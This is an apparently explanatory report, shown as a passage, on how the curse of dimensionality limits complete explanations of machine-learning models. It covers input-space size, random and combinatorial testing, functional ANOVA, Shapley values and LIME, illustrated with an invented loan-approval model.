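# The curse of dimensionality and the limits of explaining machine-learning models

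## What is the curse of dimensionality, and what would a complete explanation be?

The curse of dimensionality refers to the difficulties that appear when a problem has many variables. The number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a method that has to check every combination soon becomes unusable. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in the 1950s for a problem in planning and control, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers later applied it to learning from data. The curse also bears on how to explain to a person what a trained machine-learning model does, and on whether such an explanation could ever be complete.

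A machine-learning model is a function that takes in values and returns an output. A bank, for example, might use one to decide on loans. For each applicant, the model receives ten numbers, including income, existing debt, months in the current job and the number of missed payments. It returns a score, and the bank lends if the score reaches a fixed cut-off. The ten quantities are the model's input variables, and ten is its dimension. Its input space is the set of all combinations of values that the ten variables can take. Most of these combinations, such as one with no income, enormous debts and forty years in the current job, will never describe a real applicant, but the model still returns a score for each of them.

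The model computes its output from its input using only arithmetic. Suppose it is a small neural network with two inner layers of fifty units each. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the ten inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and one more stored number, and replaces a negative total with zero. The second layer does the same with the first layer's fifty results, and a last step of the same sort combines the second layer's results into the score. The stored numbers are called parameters. This network has 3,151 of them, which training sets and which are the same for every applicant. The hundred numbers that the two layers compute for each applicant are called activations. Each activation also counts as a dimension, so each inner layer has a state of fifty dimensions.

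### Bellman's grid

Bellman met the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. His interest began in the summer of 1949, when a colleague suggested that he work on decisions made in several stages, according to excerpts from his autobiography that his collaborator Stuart Dreyfus published in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002). Bellman named the subject dynamic programming. The preface to his 1957 book, which MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books* reprints in part, begins with a system whose state at any moment is a list of numbers. These might be positions and momenta in a mechanical system, or supply, demand and stockpiles in an economy. At each stage someone chooses an action, which changes the state.

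Bellman came to see a solution to such a problem as a policy rather than just a schedule of actions. Dreyfus quotes him describing a policy as a rule of the form "Do thus-and-thus if you find yourself in this portion of state space". A policy has to give an answer for every state the system might reach, which is why the number of variables matters. A complete explanation of a model has to meet much the same requirement.

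Bellman gave the subject its name in the preface to a 1956 technical report, which Ellis (2024) quotes in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of university lecture notes. Bellman wrote that a solution is "quite definitely not routine when the number of variables is ...", and on the same page, "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'."

Dynamic programming solves a problem in stages, and each stage needs the best result attainable from every state. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) describe the usual way to store these results, which is to pick M values for each variable and record the result at every point of the resulting grid. With N variables, the grid has M^N points. At M = 100, they considered the method extremely efficient for one variable and feasible for two. Three variables require a million stored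 numbers, which was beyond the computers of the day.

| Number of variables | Grid points at spacing 0.01 | Coefficients of a degree-5 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10^6 | 56 |
| 4 | 10^8 | 126 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 252 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 3,003 |

The first five rows come from Bellman and Dreyfus, and the last extends the same count to ten variables. A hundred points cover a line of length one at a spacing of 0.01. Each additional variable multiplies the count by a hundred, so the same spacing in ten dimensions takes 10^20 points. A computer that evaluated a billion points per second would need about 3,200 years to evaluate them all. If each of the loan model's ten variables can take a hundred values, its input space also has 10^20 points.

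The right-hand column shows the remedy that Bellman and Dreyfus proposed. They gave up storing the function point by point and stored the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it. Five variables then need 252 numbers where the grid needs ten billion. The saving depends on an assumption, namely that the function is smooth enough for a low-degree polynomial to follow it closely. (Their only numerical test had a single variable. The two methods differed there by less than 0.015, which is encouraging but says little about five.)

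So from early on, the curse applied to someone who can assume little about the function. Rust, Traub and Wozniakowski later made this exact. They define the complexity of a problem as the least computation any deterministic algorithm needs to get within a chosen error of the answer in the worst case. A problem suffers from the curse if its complexity grows exponentially with the dimension. *Curse of dimension*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists numerical integration, the approximation of functions and the search for a function's overall minimum as problems that do. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can avoid the curse for these problems. Convex optimisation does not suffer from it. There the function is bowl-shaped, so any low point that a search settles in is the lowest. Whether a problem is exponentially hard therefore depends on the kind of function as well as the number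 of variables.

### Covering, learning and understanding

People use the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for difficulties with three different tasks. Bellman's task was to cover a space by doing some work at every point of a grid. A statistician's task is to learn a function from samples, using the known outputs for some inputs to infer the rest. The task in this report is to understand a function that a machine has already learned.

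With n yes/no variables there are 2^n combinations of values. Ellis points out that there are 2^(2^n) ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination, and each of these is a possible function. Four variables give 16 combinations and 65,536 possible functions. Ten give 1,024 combinations, and the number of possible functions has 309 digits. If any of those functions might be the true one, a learner who has seen the output for 1,023 combinations still knows nothing about the last. Ellis contrasts this with a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 observations per variable. For 16 yes/no variables, 16 observations per variable makes 256 observations, but there are 65,536 combinations. He allows that the rule may suit linear regression, which adds up a separate effect for each variable and so has few quantities to estimate. Models with many variables do still learn from samples that cover few of the combinations,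 because the functions that matter in practice are far from arbitrary.

The work of understanding a model starts after it has been trained. The bank owns the loan model, so it can run the model on any applicant, real or invented, as often as it likes, and it can print out every parameter. It has plenty of data about the function but too little human time to study it. The curse is usually raised as a question of how to learn a function without an exponential amount of data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, who researches the inner structure of neural networks, writes that it is equally a question of how to understand a function without an exponential amount of time, and that every approach to interpretability has to overcome it somehow.

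A model can learn to predict well without people understanding its predictions. One that predicts repayment well for nearly all loan applicants has overcome the shortage of samples, but its accuracy does not help a loan officer explain why it turned somebody down.

### What counts as an explanation

Whether a model "has an explanation" depends heavily on the standard that one sets. To see the standards come apart, suppose that the loan model's decisions happen to follow a simple rule, which nobody at the bank knows. The model approves an applicant whose debt is below 40 per cent of income. For anyone with less than six months in the current job, the limit is 20 per cent. The other seven input variables make no difference to the decision. (The exact score may still vary with them; for simplicity, the output to explain is the decision alone.)

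Anna earns 40,000 a year, owes 18,000 and has been in her job for five years. Her debt is 45 per cent of her income. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with a debt below 16,000. This is a correct local explanation, which means that it explains the model's output for one input or its close surroundings. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's output for that image, are also local. Olah lists studying the neighbourhood around one data point as one possible answer to the curse.

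Ben also earns 40,000. He owes 12,000 and started his job three months ago. The bank refuses him too. The explanation it gave Anna doesn't help him, because his debt is already well under 16,000. Her explanation was correct for her own case, but it doesn't explain the model as a whole.

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over its whole input space, or over a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose an analyst at the bank goes through 10,000 past applications and proposes that the model approves people whose debt is below 40 per cent of their income. This explanation matches the model's decision in 9,800 cases. The other 200 are people like Ben, who are new in their jobs and have debts between 20 and 40 per cent of their income.

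An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model does, and completely faithful if it never disagrees. The analyst's rule is 98 per cent faithful on past applicants. That is an average-case claim, which holds for typical inputs drawn from some distribution. A worst-case claim has to hold for every input, so Ben's case alone refutes the claim that the rule always agrees with the model. The average-case figure depends on the distribution as well as the rule. If the bank opened a branch in a town where a new factory had just hired half the working population, agreement might drop to 80 per cent there, even though the model and the explanation were the same.

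A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model computes, regardless of whether Ben would have repaid the loan. Loan officers may find an explanation sensible and familiar even if it has little to do with that computation, and a faithful explanation may show that the model follows a foolish rule.

An account can also be completely faithful and still leave most of the model unexplained. Take the statement that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. It is true of all 10^20 inputs, so it passes the worst-case test that the analyst's rule failed. A regulator might value it a good deal, but no one could determine from it who gets a loan. A complete explanation is a global explanation from which a person could work out the model's output for every input. The analyst's rule becomes complete only when it includes the clause about new jobs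 and the assurance that nothing else matters.

That assurance is hard to establish because it covers every combination of the other seven variables. Ten thousand past applications are not enough. There might be an exception for applicants with four missed payments, a very large loan and a recently opened account, and the bank may never have had such a customer.

A function with a huge input space can still have a short and complete explanation. In this invented example, three sentences completely explain a function with 10^20 possible inputs. The size of the input space does rule out finding or checking such an explanation by going through the inputs one at a time. Counting the inputs does not show whether trained networks follow rules as short as these.

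### Four meanings of "resists explanation"

People who say that models with many inputs resist explanation may have quite different claims in mind, and the claims need different evidence.

The strongest claim, that a complete explanation is impossible in principle, is false of the loan model if taken literally. A table with 10^20 lines would give the decision for every input, and the 3,151 parameters contain the same information in a few pages. Someone could do the calculation for Ben by hand and arrive at the refusal. The claim becomes interesting only with a further condition, such as that the explanation be much shorter than the model and still right for every input. It is then a mathematical statement, and one can ask for a proof.

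Another claim is that the explanation is too long for a person to hold in mind. The clerk gets the right answer for Ben but cannot say what would happen if Ben's debt were halved without redoing the calculation. The explanation is correct and finite, but it does not help the clerk understand the model's behaviour as a whole. The length a person can manage depends on the reader and on whether they have notes, diagrams or software, so testing this claim requires experiments with people.

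An explanation may also be infeasible to compute. The three-sentence rule is easy to remember, but finding it, or guaranteeing that it has no exceptions, could take more computation than anyone has. Running through the whole grid would take those 3,200 years, but that is only one crude method, and a procedure that worked from the parameters might finish in seconds. A serious claim that an explanation is infeasible to compute has to cover the best possible algorithm, as the definition by Rust and colleagues does.

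Or the bank's network may have a short, checkable explanation that nobody has yet had the tools or patience to find. This is hard to tell apart from impossibility, because in both cases we see only failed attempts. A proof that some functions have no short explanation does not establish whether the bank's model is one of them, and a research team's failure to explain a particular network is weak evidence that nobody could.

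## How much of a model's input space can be checked?

The most direct way to establish that an explanation has no exceptions is to run the model on every possible input and compare its outputs with the explanation. This works for a small enough model. A laptop can check all 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations of twenty yes/no variables in moments. But most models that people want explained have far more than twenty variables.

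### Counting the inputs

| Input | Number of possible inputs |
|---|---|
| 20 yes/no variables | 1,048,576 |
| The loan model: 10 variables with 100 values each | 10^20 |
| A 28 by 28 image in black and white | about 10^236 |
| The same image in 256 shades of grey | about 10^1888 |
| A text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 | about 10^4814 |

A 28 by 28 image, about the size of an icon on a screen, has 784 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10^80 of them) had been a computer checking a billion images a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^107 images.

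The last row describes GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is small by today's standards. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Some later models accept a million. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of possible million-token texts would have about 4.7 million digits.

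Nearly all of the 10^236 images look like the static on an untuned television. Whether we need to check them depends on the claim. They don't affect a claim about how well a model reads handwritten digits on average, but they matter for a worst-case claim and to anyone worried about inputs an attacker might choose.

Formal verification uses a model's parameters to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, without running the model on each one, though the proofs can require a great deal of computation. A tester who only runs the model has to decide which inputs to try and what to infer from the results about the rest.

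### Why nearby examples are scarce

If similar inputs get similar outputs, each test also covers the inputs around it. An analyst might check the bank's explanation to Anna by looking up past applicants who resemble her, but with ten variables there may not be any.

Suppose, for simplicity, that applicants are spread evenly over the range of every variable and that the variables are independent. With one variable, an interval that covers 1 per cent of the range holds 1 per cent of the applicants. With two, a square that holds 1 per cent needs sides that cover a tenth of each range, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With d variables, a cube that holds 1 per cent needs edges that cover 0.01^(1/d) of each range, which is 63 per cent for ten variables and 95.5 per cent for a hundred.

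If the bank has 10,000 past applicants and the analyst wants the hundred in a cube around Anna, the cube has to span 63 per cent of the range of every variable. If incomes run from zero to 200,000, the incomes of applicants in the cube can differ by as much as 126,000. A cube with edges of a tenth of each range would hold people who really are like Anna, but it would contain only one applicant in ten billion.

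The bank can invent applicants close to Anna and run the model on them, so a lack of real neighbours is less of an obstacle to studying the model than it was to training it. But the loan model's input space contains ten billion cubes with edges of a tenth, and a local explanation that holds throughout one of them gives no information about the others.

In high dimensions, even the meaning of "nearest" can become unclear. If every pixel in two black-and-white images of 784 pixels is set by a coin toss, the images differ in 392 pixels on average. The standard deviation is only 14, so nearly every such pair differs in between 350 and 434 pixels. If you compare one random image with a thousand others, the closest is not much closer than the farthest. With four pixels, the average difference is two and the standard deviation is one, so some pairs are identical and others differ in every pixel.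 As the number of pixels grows, the average distance grows faster than the variation around it, because the chance variations from individual pixels largely cancel.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version for a fixed number of data points. D is the distance from a query point, chosen independently of the data, to a random data point. If the variance of D divided by the square of its mean shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, then for any ε above zero, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one approaches 1. The same holds if a fixed power of D meets this condition. The theorem applies to the coin-toss images because the ratio for D is one divided by the number of pixels.

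A limit as the dimension goes to infinity might not matter in practice, so they also ran simulations with a million evenly spread points. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest. That ratio fell to around ten in ten dimensions and to four in twenty.

The result holds only for some data with many variables, though people sometimes quote it as if it held for all. The variables need not be independent, since in one of the paper's examples each variable is correlated with all the others and the distances still converge. But the condition fails when the data has enough structure. When Beyer and colleagues generated points on a flat plane inside a space of up to a hundred dimensions, the distances behaved much as they do in two dimensions. Similarly, if the query point is sure to fall inside a cluster, the points of that cluster are clearly closer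 than everything else, although picking the nearest among them soon becomes meaningless.

Real data can show much less contrast between near and far points than people expect from maps and rooms, though far more than coin tosses would give. The same researchers took about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers that summarised its colours. For 15 per cent of queries, at least half of all the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one.

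Realistic inputs may therefore have meaningful neighbours, particularly if their intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways they vary) is low. This helps with average-case claims about those inputs, but worst-case claims also have to cover the static, where it does not help.

### What random tests establish

In random testing, the tester draws n inputs independently from the distribution the model will receive in use, runs the model on each, and counts failures. This method doesn't depend on nearness between inputs. A failure can be anything the tester can recognise, such as a wrong answer or an explanation that doesn't match the model.

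If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. At p = 3/n this is close to e^−3, or about 5 per cent, and it is lower still for larger p. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The formula does not include the number of input variables, so random testing avoids the curse of dimensionality for average-case claims. Suppose the analyst tests the full three-sentence rule for the loan model on 10,000 randomly drawn applicants and finds no disagreement. The rule then disagrees with the model on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 applicants. The same figure would hold for a model with 784 inputs or a million.

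This is still a modest guarantee for a model that many people use. A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, it could fail up to about 3,000 times a day, though the true number might be zero. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take about three billion tests without a failure.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. If a model always fails on a rare kind of input that makes up one in ten million inputs during testing, a million random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The bound is still correct, because the failure rate on that distribution is very low. But if this kind of input later becomes one in a hundred, the same model fails ten million times in a billion uses. The factory town in the loan example is a milder case of the same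 problem.

An attacker who searches for failures causes a more extreme shift. They can start from an ordinary input, change it a little at a time, keep the changes that push the model towards a mistake, and use the result as often as they like. Such a search may take an afternoon to find a failure too rare for any realistic amount of random testing to turn up. The 3/n bound applies to inputs drawn at random, so it doesn't measure how hard failures are to find on purpose.

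If a tester finds a failure, repairs the model and reruns the same million inputs, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because the repair was aimed at those inputs. The tester has to draw a new sample.

### Covering every small combination

Combinatorial testing chooses inputs that cover every combination of values within each small group of variables, instead of every combination of all the variables. The inputs form a table called a covering array, with one row per test and one column per variable. For any t columns in an array of strength t, every combination of their values appears in at least one row.

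Here is an array of strength 2 for four yes/no variables, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Five tests do the job, where trying every combination would take sixteen.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. For twenty yes/no variables, eight tests are enough to cover every pair of values for any two variables, while testing every combination of all twenty would take 1,048,576 tests. The number eight follows from a theorem that several mathematicians proved independently around 1970. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes the construction. The first test sets every variable to 0. In the other seven tests, each variable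 takes the value 1 exactly four times, and no two variables follow the same pattern.

Two variables that are each 1 in four of the same seven tests must both be 1 in at least one of them, because four plus four is more than seven. Their patterns differ but contain equally many 1s, so there is also a test where only the first is 1 and another where only the second is. Both are 0 in the opening test, so the eight tests cover all four combinations. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so eight tests can handle up to 35 variables, compared with 15 for seven tests.

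By the same formula, thirteen tests cover every pair of pixels in the 28 by 28 image. For most other kinds of array, nobody knows the smallest possible size. The general problem of finding it is unsolved, according to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), but software can build arrays that are good enough to use.

The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but much faster with t and with the number of values per variable. If each variable has v values, any t of them have v^t combinations. One test can contain only one of those, so an array needs at least v^t tests. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10^20 combinations, as many as the loan model. They estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover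 every combination of values for any four inputs.

Testing three-way combinations of variables gives the bank's analyst a better check than another batch of past applications. The analyst's first rule was wrong about people like Ben, who are described by three variables: income, debt and months in the current job. If the analyst chooses ten levels for each of the ten variables and covers every three-way combination, some test will combine a debt of 30 per cent of income with a brand-new job, and the analyst will see the disagreement. This takes at least 1,000 tests, and probably a few thousand.

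The analyst could not rule out an exception for applicants with four missed payments, a very large loan and a recently opened account. This exception is harder to catch because a refusal is only surprising if the rule would otherwise approve the applicant, so the tests must also include a low enough debt and a high enough income. Covering all five variables takes at least 100,000 tests. A computer can run those in seconds, but the analyst would have to think of covering five variables rather than three.

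Much also depends on the chosen levels. If the shortest time in a job on the list is one year, no test includes a new job and the array misses Ben's case. Testers usually address this by sorting each variable's values into groups that the system should treat alike and testing one value from each group. Choosing those groups takes some guesswork when nobody understands the model yet.

Testers of ordinary software also need to know the right output for every test. An analyst checking an explanation doesn't, because the analyst only has to compare the decision the explanation predicts with the model's. But anyone who wants to know whether refusing Ben was the right decision does need to know the right output.

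### How many variables does a fault involve?

Covering all combinations of t variables finds every fault only if no fault needs more than t variables to trigger it. In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to study how many variables real faults need. They read failure reports and counted the conditions that had to hold at the same time for the failure to occur. In the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues did this for 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data system and compared the result with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server.

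*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, lists these figures alongside later ones for network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by at most the stated number of variables.

| Variables | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
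| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

No failure in the table involved more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, calls testing all combinations of four to six variables "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason". It cites several studies in which such tests caught every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but warns that they are not guaranteed to find all defects.

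The evidence has gaps. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions. More importantly, a failure is reported only if somebody runs into it. A fault that occurs only when ten variables each take one particular value out of ten would show up in one random input in ten billion, so it could remain in a program for years without being reported. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo expected the faults left in products already on the market to be more complex, because testing should have removed the simple ones. The medical devices did not fit this expectation, as their faults were among the simplest. The network security products, which were also in use, fit it better, with only 17 per cent of their failures coming from a single variable.

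These findings may not apply to a trained model. Kuhn and colleagues suggest in their 2010 guide that faults involve few variables because programmers write simple conditions. Of 7,685 conditions in aircraft software, 74 per cent mentioned one variable and 94 per cent at most two, although one mentioned nineteen. Programmers don't write the conditions in a neural network. Every unit in the loan model's first layer combines all ten inputs, so each of its conditions can involve every variable. The model's decisions may still depend on only a few variables at a time, as they do in the invented rule, but this has to be checked for each model. Records of bugs in browsers and medical devices are poor evidence for it.

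Of the thirteen test images that cover every pair of pixels, one is blank and the other twelve are speckle, with slightly more than half of their pixels black. None of them looks like a digit. A program that reads digits has to respond to strokes and loops, which consist of dozens of pixels, so we can learn almost nothing about how it recognizes them by testing pairs of pixels.

A tester can apply the method to descriptions of images instead of pixels. For a camera system in a car, the variables might be the weather, the time of day, the type of road and whether a pedestrian is present. An array over these variables is small, and it would include a test with a pedestrian in fog at night. But an enormous number of images fit that description, and the system may handle the one the tester picked and fail on another.

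## Why can input variables not be explained one at a time?

Nobody can go through 10^20 applicants, but an analyst could describe how income affects the loan model's output, then how debt does, and so on for all ten input variables. At a hundred values per variable, that takes a thousand numbers. If the output is a sum of ten separate effects, one for each variable, those numbers explain it completely. If some variables act jointly, the ten descriptions miss part of what the model does, and for some functions they miss all of it.

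### Single effects and joint effects

The functional ANOVA decomposition splits a function into separate and joint effects. (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, but this is not the classical test that compares the averages of several groups.) Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, write it as a sum:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + g₁₂…ₙ(x)

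The constant g₀ is the average output. The single effect gⱼ is how much the average changes when variable j is fixed at xⱼ and the others vary. The pair effect gⱼₖ is what fixing both j and k adds beyond the constant and their two single effects. Triples and larger groups follow the same pattern, and the last term is whatever remains, so the sum always equals the output exactly. If the input variables are independent, this method gives exactly one decomposition. An interaction of order k is a term with k variables that isn't zero everywhere.

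Ben's refusal involves an interaction between his debt and his new job. Suppose that, among applicants whose debt is below 40 per cent of income, half owe more than 20 per cent, half are new in their jobs, and the two are independent. Within this group, the model refuses only those who, like Ben, have both the larger debt and a new job. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the group's average output is 0.75. The average is 0.5 among those with the larger debt, so the single effect of the larger debt is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The single effect of a new job is also −0.25. For Ben, the constant and the two single effects add up to 0.25, but the model's output is 0. The difference, −0.25, is the pair effect.

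There is one term for every subset of the variables, which makes 2^n terms in all.

| Terms | 10 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 10 | 100 |
| Pairs | 45 | 4,950 |
| Triples | 120 | 161,700 |
| Groups of five | 252 | 75,287,520 |
| All orders, with the constant | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Each term is itself a function. For two loan variables with a hundred values each, the pair effect is a table of 10,000 numbers. But the counts include every possible term, and in a particular model nearly all of the terms may be zero or too small to matter.

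### A function with no single effects

The exclusive-or of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. If separate fair coin flips set the bits, the output averages 0.5. When x₁ is 1, the output is the opposite of x₂, and when x₁ is 0, the output equals x₂, so the average is 0.5 in both cases. The same is true for x₂. Both single effects are therefore zero everywhere, and a chart of either one is a flat line. An analyst who looked only at these charts would conclude that neither bit matters, although together they determine the output.

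Many explanation methods give each variable a score for one particular input instead of drawing a chart. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine learning the values of an input one at a time, in a random order, and updating the average output after each. A variable's Shapley value is the average jump at the moment its value becomes known. If A(W) is the average output when the variables in the set W have their values from this input and the rest vary, then

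φⱼ = Σ [ |W|! (n − |W| − 1)! / n! ] × [ A(W with j) − A(W) ],

where the sum runs over all sets W that leave out j. (There are 2^(n−1) such sets, so software usually estimates the sum. SHAP is the most popular method for doing so.)

At the input (1,0), learning x₁ first does not change the average, and learning it second moves the average from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the mean of these two changes, +0.25. At (1,1), learning x₁ second instead moves the average from 0.5 to 0, so its Shapley value is −0.25.

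| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In exclusive-or, x₁ = 1 raises the output when x₂ = 0 and lowers it when x₂ = 1. Someone who sees the scores for only one input can't tell that the effect is joint. For example, the function 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ has the same output and the same two scores as exclusive-or at (1,0), but each of its variables acts alone. The two functions disagree on the other three inputs.

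Parity extends exclusive-or to n bits. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Someone who knows all but one of the bits still can't predict the output better than chance, so every term of the decomposition is zero except the constant and the one for all n bits together. When the bits are revealed one at a time, only the last one changes the average output, and each bit comes last in one order out of n. With a hundred bits, every bit scores +0.005 or −0.005, and all of them have the same score at any given input. The rule that the output is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 explains the function completely, so a joint effect can be simple to describe even when it can't be described one variable at a time.

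### Scores for groups of variables

An interaction index scores groups of variables as well as single ones. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) motivates its index with the example of a loan applicant who has an income of 20,000 and a debt of 90,000. The model refuses the loan and might still refuse it if just one of these were better, but it would be odd to say that neither had any effect.

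Their index, the Banzhaf interaction index, compares the applicant with a baseline, such as an average customer whom the model approves. Let v(S) be the change in output when the variables in S switch from the baseline to the applicant's values. The joint effect of income and debt is

v(both) − v(income) − v(debt) + v(neither).

If either problem alone is enough for a refusal, this is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. The pair's score of +1 shows that the two problems overlap, because together they do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. Each variable's single score of −0.5 does not show this overlap, and might suggest that solving one problem gets the applicant halfway to a loan. With more variables, the index averages the same sum over every combination of the other variables. Patel and colleagues prove that it is the only index that satisfies four conditions they consider natural. One condition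 is that a group that contributes more in every context must get a higher score.

They also describe a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie", which a model classifies as positive. LIME, which scores words individually, gives strongly negative scores to both "not" and "bad", but removing either word makes the model classify the review as negative.

A full set of group scores has as many entries as the ANOVA decomposition has terms. An analyst can limit the scores to groups of two or three variables, but will then miss interactions among four, such as the parity of four bits.

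### Opposite effects that cancel out

Exclusive-or may look like a special trick, but the same cancellation happens in ordinary regression problems. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, generated data from the formula

Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ · [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. All three variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1. When X₃ is negative, Y falls by 6 for each unit of X₂, and when X₃ is positive, Y rises by 6.

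In one study, researchers trained a model on 1,000 data points and drew a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one variable takes each of its values in turn. The plot for X₂ was almost flat. When they drew a separate curve for each data point, some curves rose and others fell. This shows that X₂ interacts with another variable but doesn't identify which one. A plot of X₂ and X₃ together shows that it is X₃. With a hundred variables, though, the analyst would have to find that plot among 4,950 possible pairs, and an interaction of three variables might not appear in any of them.

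Herbinger and colleagues developed GADGET, a method that divides the input space into regions where the separate curves agree as closely as possible. In their opening example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the hour of the day and other variables. The hour has a different effect on working days than on other days, but the average curve doesn't show this. Splitting the data into these two groups gives a curve for each that describes it fairly well. This kind of explanation, sometimes called regional, lies between a local and a global one.

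Splitting the inputs into regions works well if a few splits remove most of the inconsistency in a variable's effect. It would fail for parity on ten bits. Fixing one bit leaves the effect of every other bit as inconsistent as before, so no first split is better than any other. To give the tenth bit a consistent effect within every region, the analyst would need 512 regions, one for each setting of the other nine bits.

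Even when variables don't interact, describing every one separately can produce too much to read. Molnar and colleagues mention a study that predicted personality from 1,821 variables recorded by smartphones. Other researchers sorted these variables into groups, such as app use and music, and scored each group as a whole. A group's score includes the interactions within the group, but it doesn't show how the group affects the prediction, and it is of little use if nobody can say what the group's variables have in common.

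### Correlated inputs

Interactions are a property of the model, while correlations between input variables are a property of the data. Parity has interactions even when its bits are independent, and a model that adds up its inputs has none even when they are strongly correlated. Correlations also make it hard to study one variable at a time, because varying one while holding the rest fixed can produce inputs that could never occur.

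*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) also uses the example of bicycle rentals. If an analyst changes the month but not the season, the model may have to predict rentals for July in winter. The loan model has the same problem. A partial dependence plot for missed payments sets the number to twelve for every applicant, including those who opened their first account last month. Training did not constrain the model's predictions for such applicants, but the plot gives those predictions the same weight as any others.

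Kleinau and colleagues avoid this by using only real data. To explain a winter weekend, they look at hourly rentals on other winter weekends. Each added variable leaves fewer matching records, so with many variables the method runs into the shortage of close neighbours. Their program keeps at least the 50 most similar records and shows how similar they are, so that the user can decide how far to trust the curve.

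Another remedy is to let correlated variables change together, but this alters what the scores mean. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income and no one else, ignoring how much tax they paid. In the data, income and tax are both high for half the applicants and both low for the other half. For an applicant with a high income, Shapley values that vary the inputs independently give +0.5 to income and 0 to tax. If the calculation respects the correlation, each variable gets +0.25, because income can be inferred from tax. Molnar and colleagues describe the first kind of score as true to the model and the second as true to the data. A regulator who wants to know whether the model uses the tax figure needs the first kind, even though its calculation includes applicants with a high income and low tax, who never appear in the data.

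Correlation also makes it harder to say which variables matter in general. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument is based on the fact that training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different variables. If one model uses income and another uses tax, a single ranking can't be right about both. This is less of a problem for a bank that only wants to explain the model it has.

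### LIME and the loss of locality

A curved surface looks flat from close up, so a model with many interactions might still behave like a simple sum near a single input. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, relies on this idea. For tabular data, it generates random inputs by drawing each variable independently from a bell curve fitted to the data. It runs the model on all of them and gives more weight to those closer to the input it is explaining. Then it selects a few variables, fits a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs, and presents the weights in this sum as the explanation.

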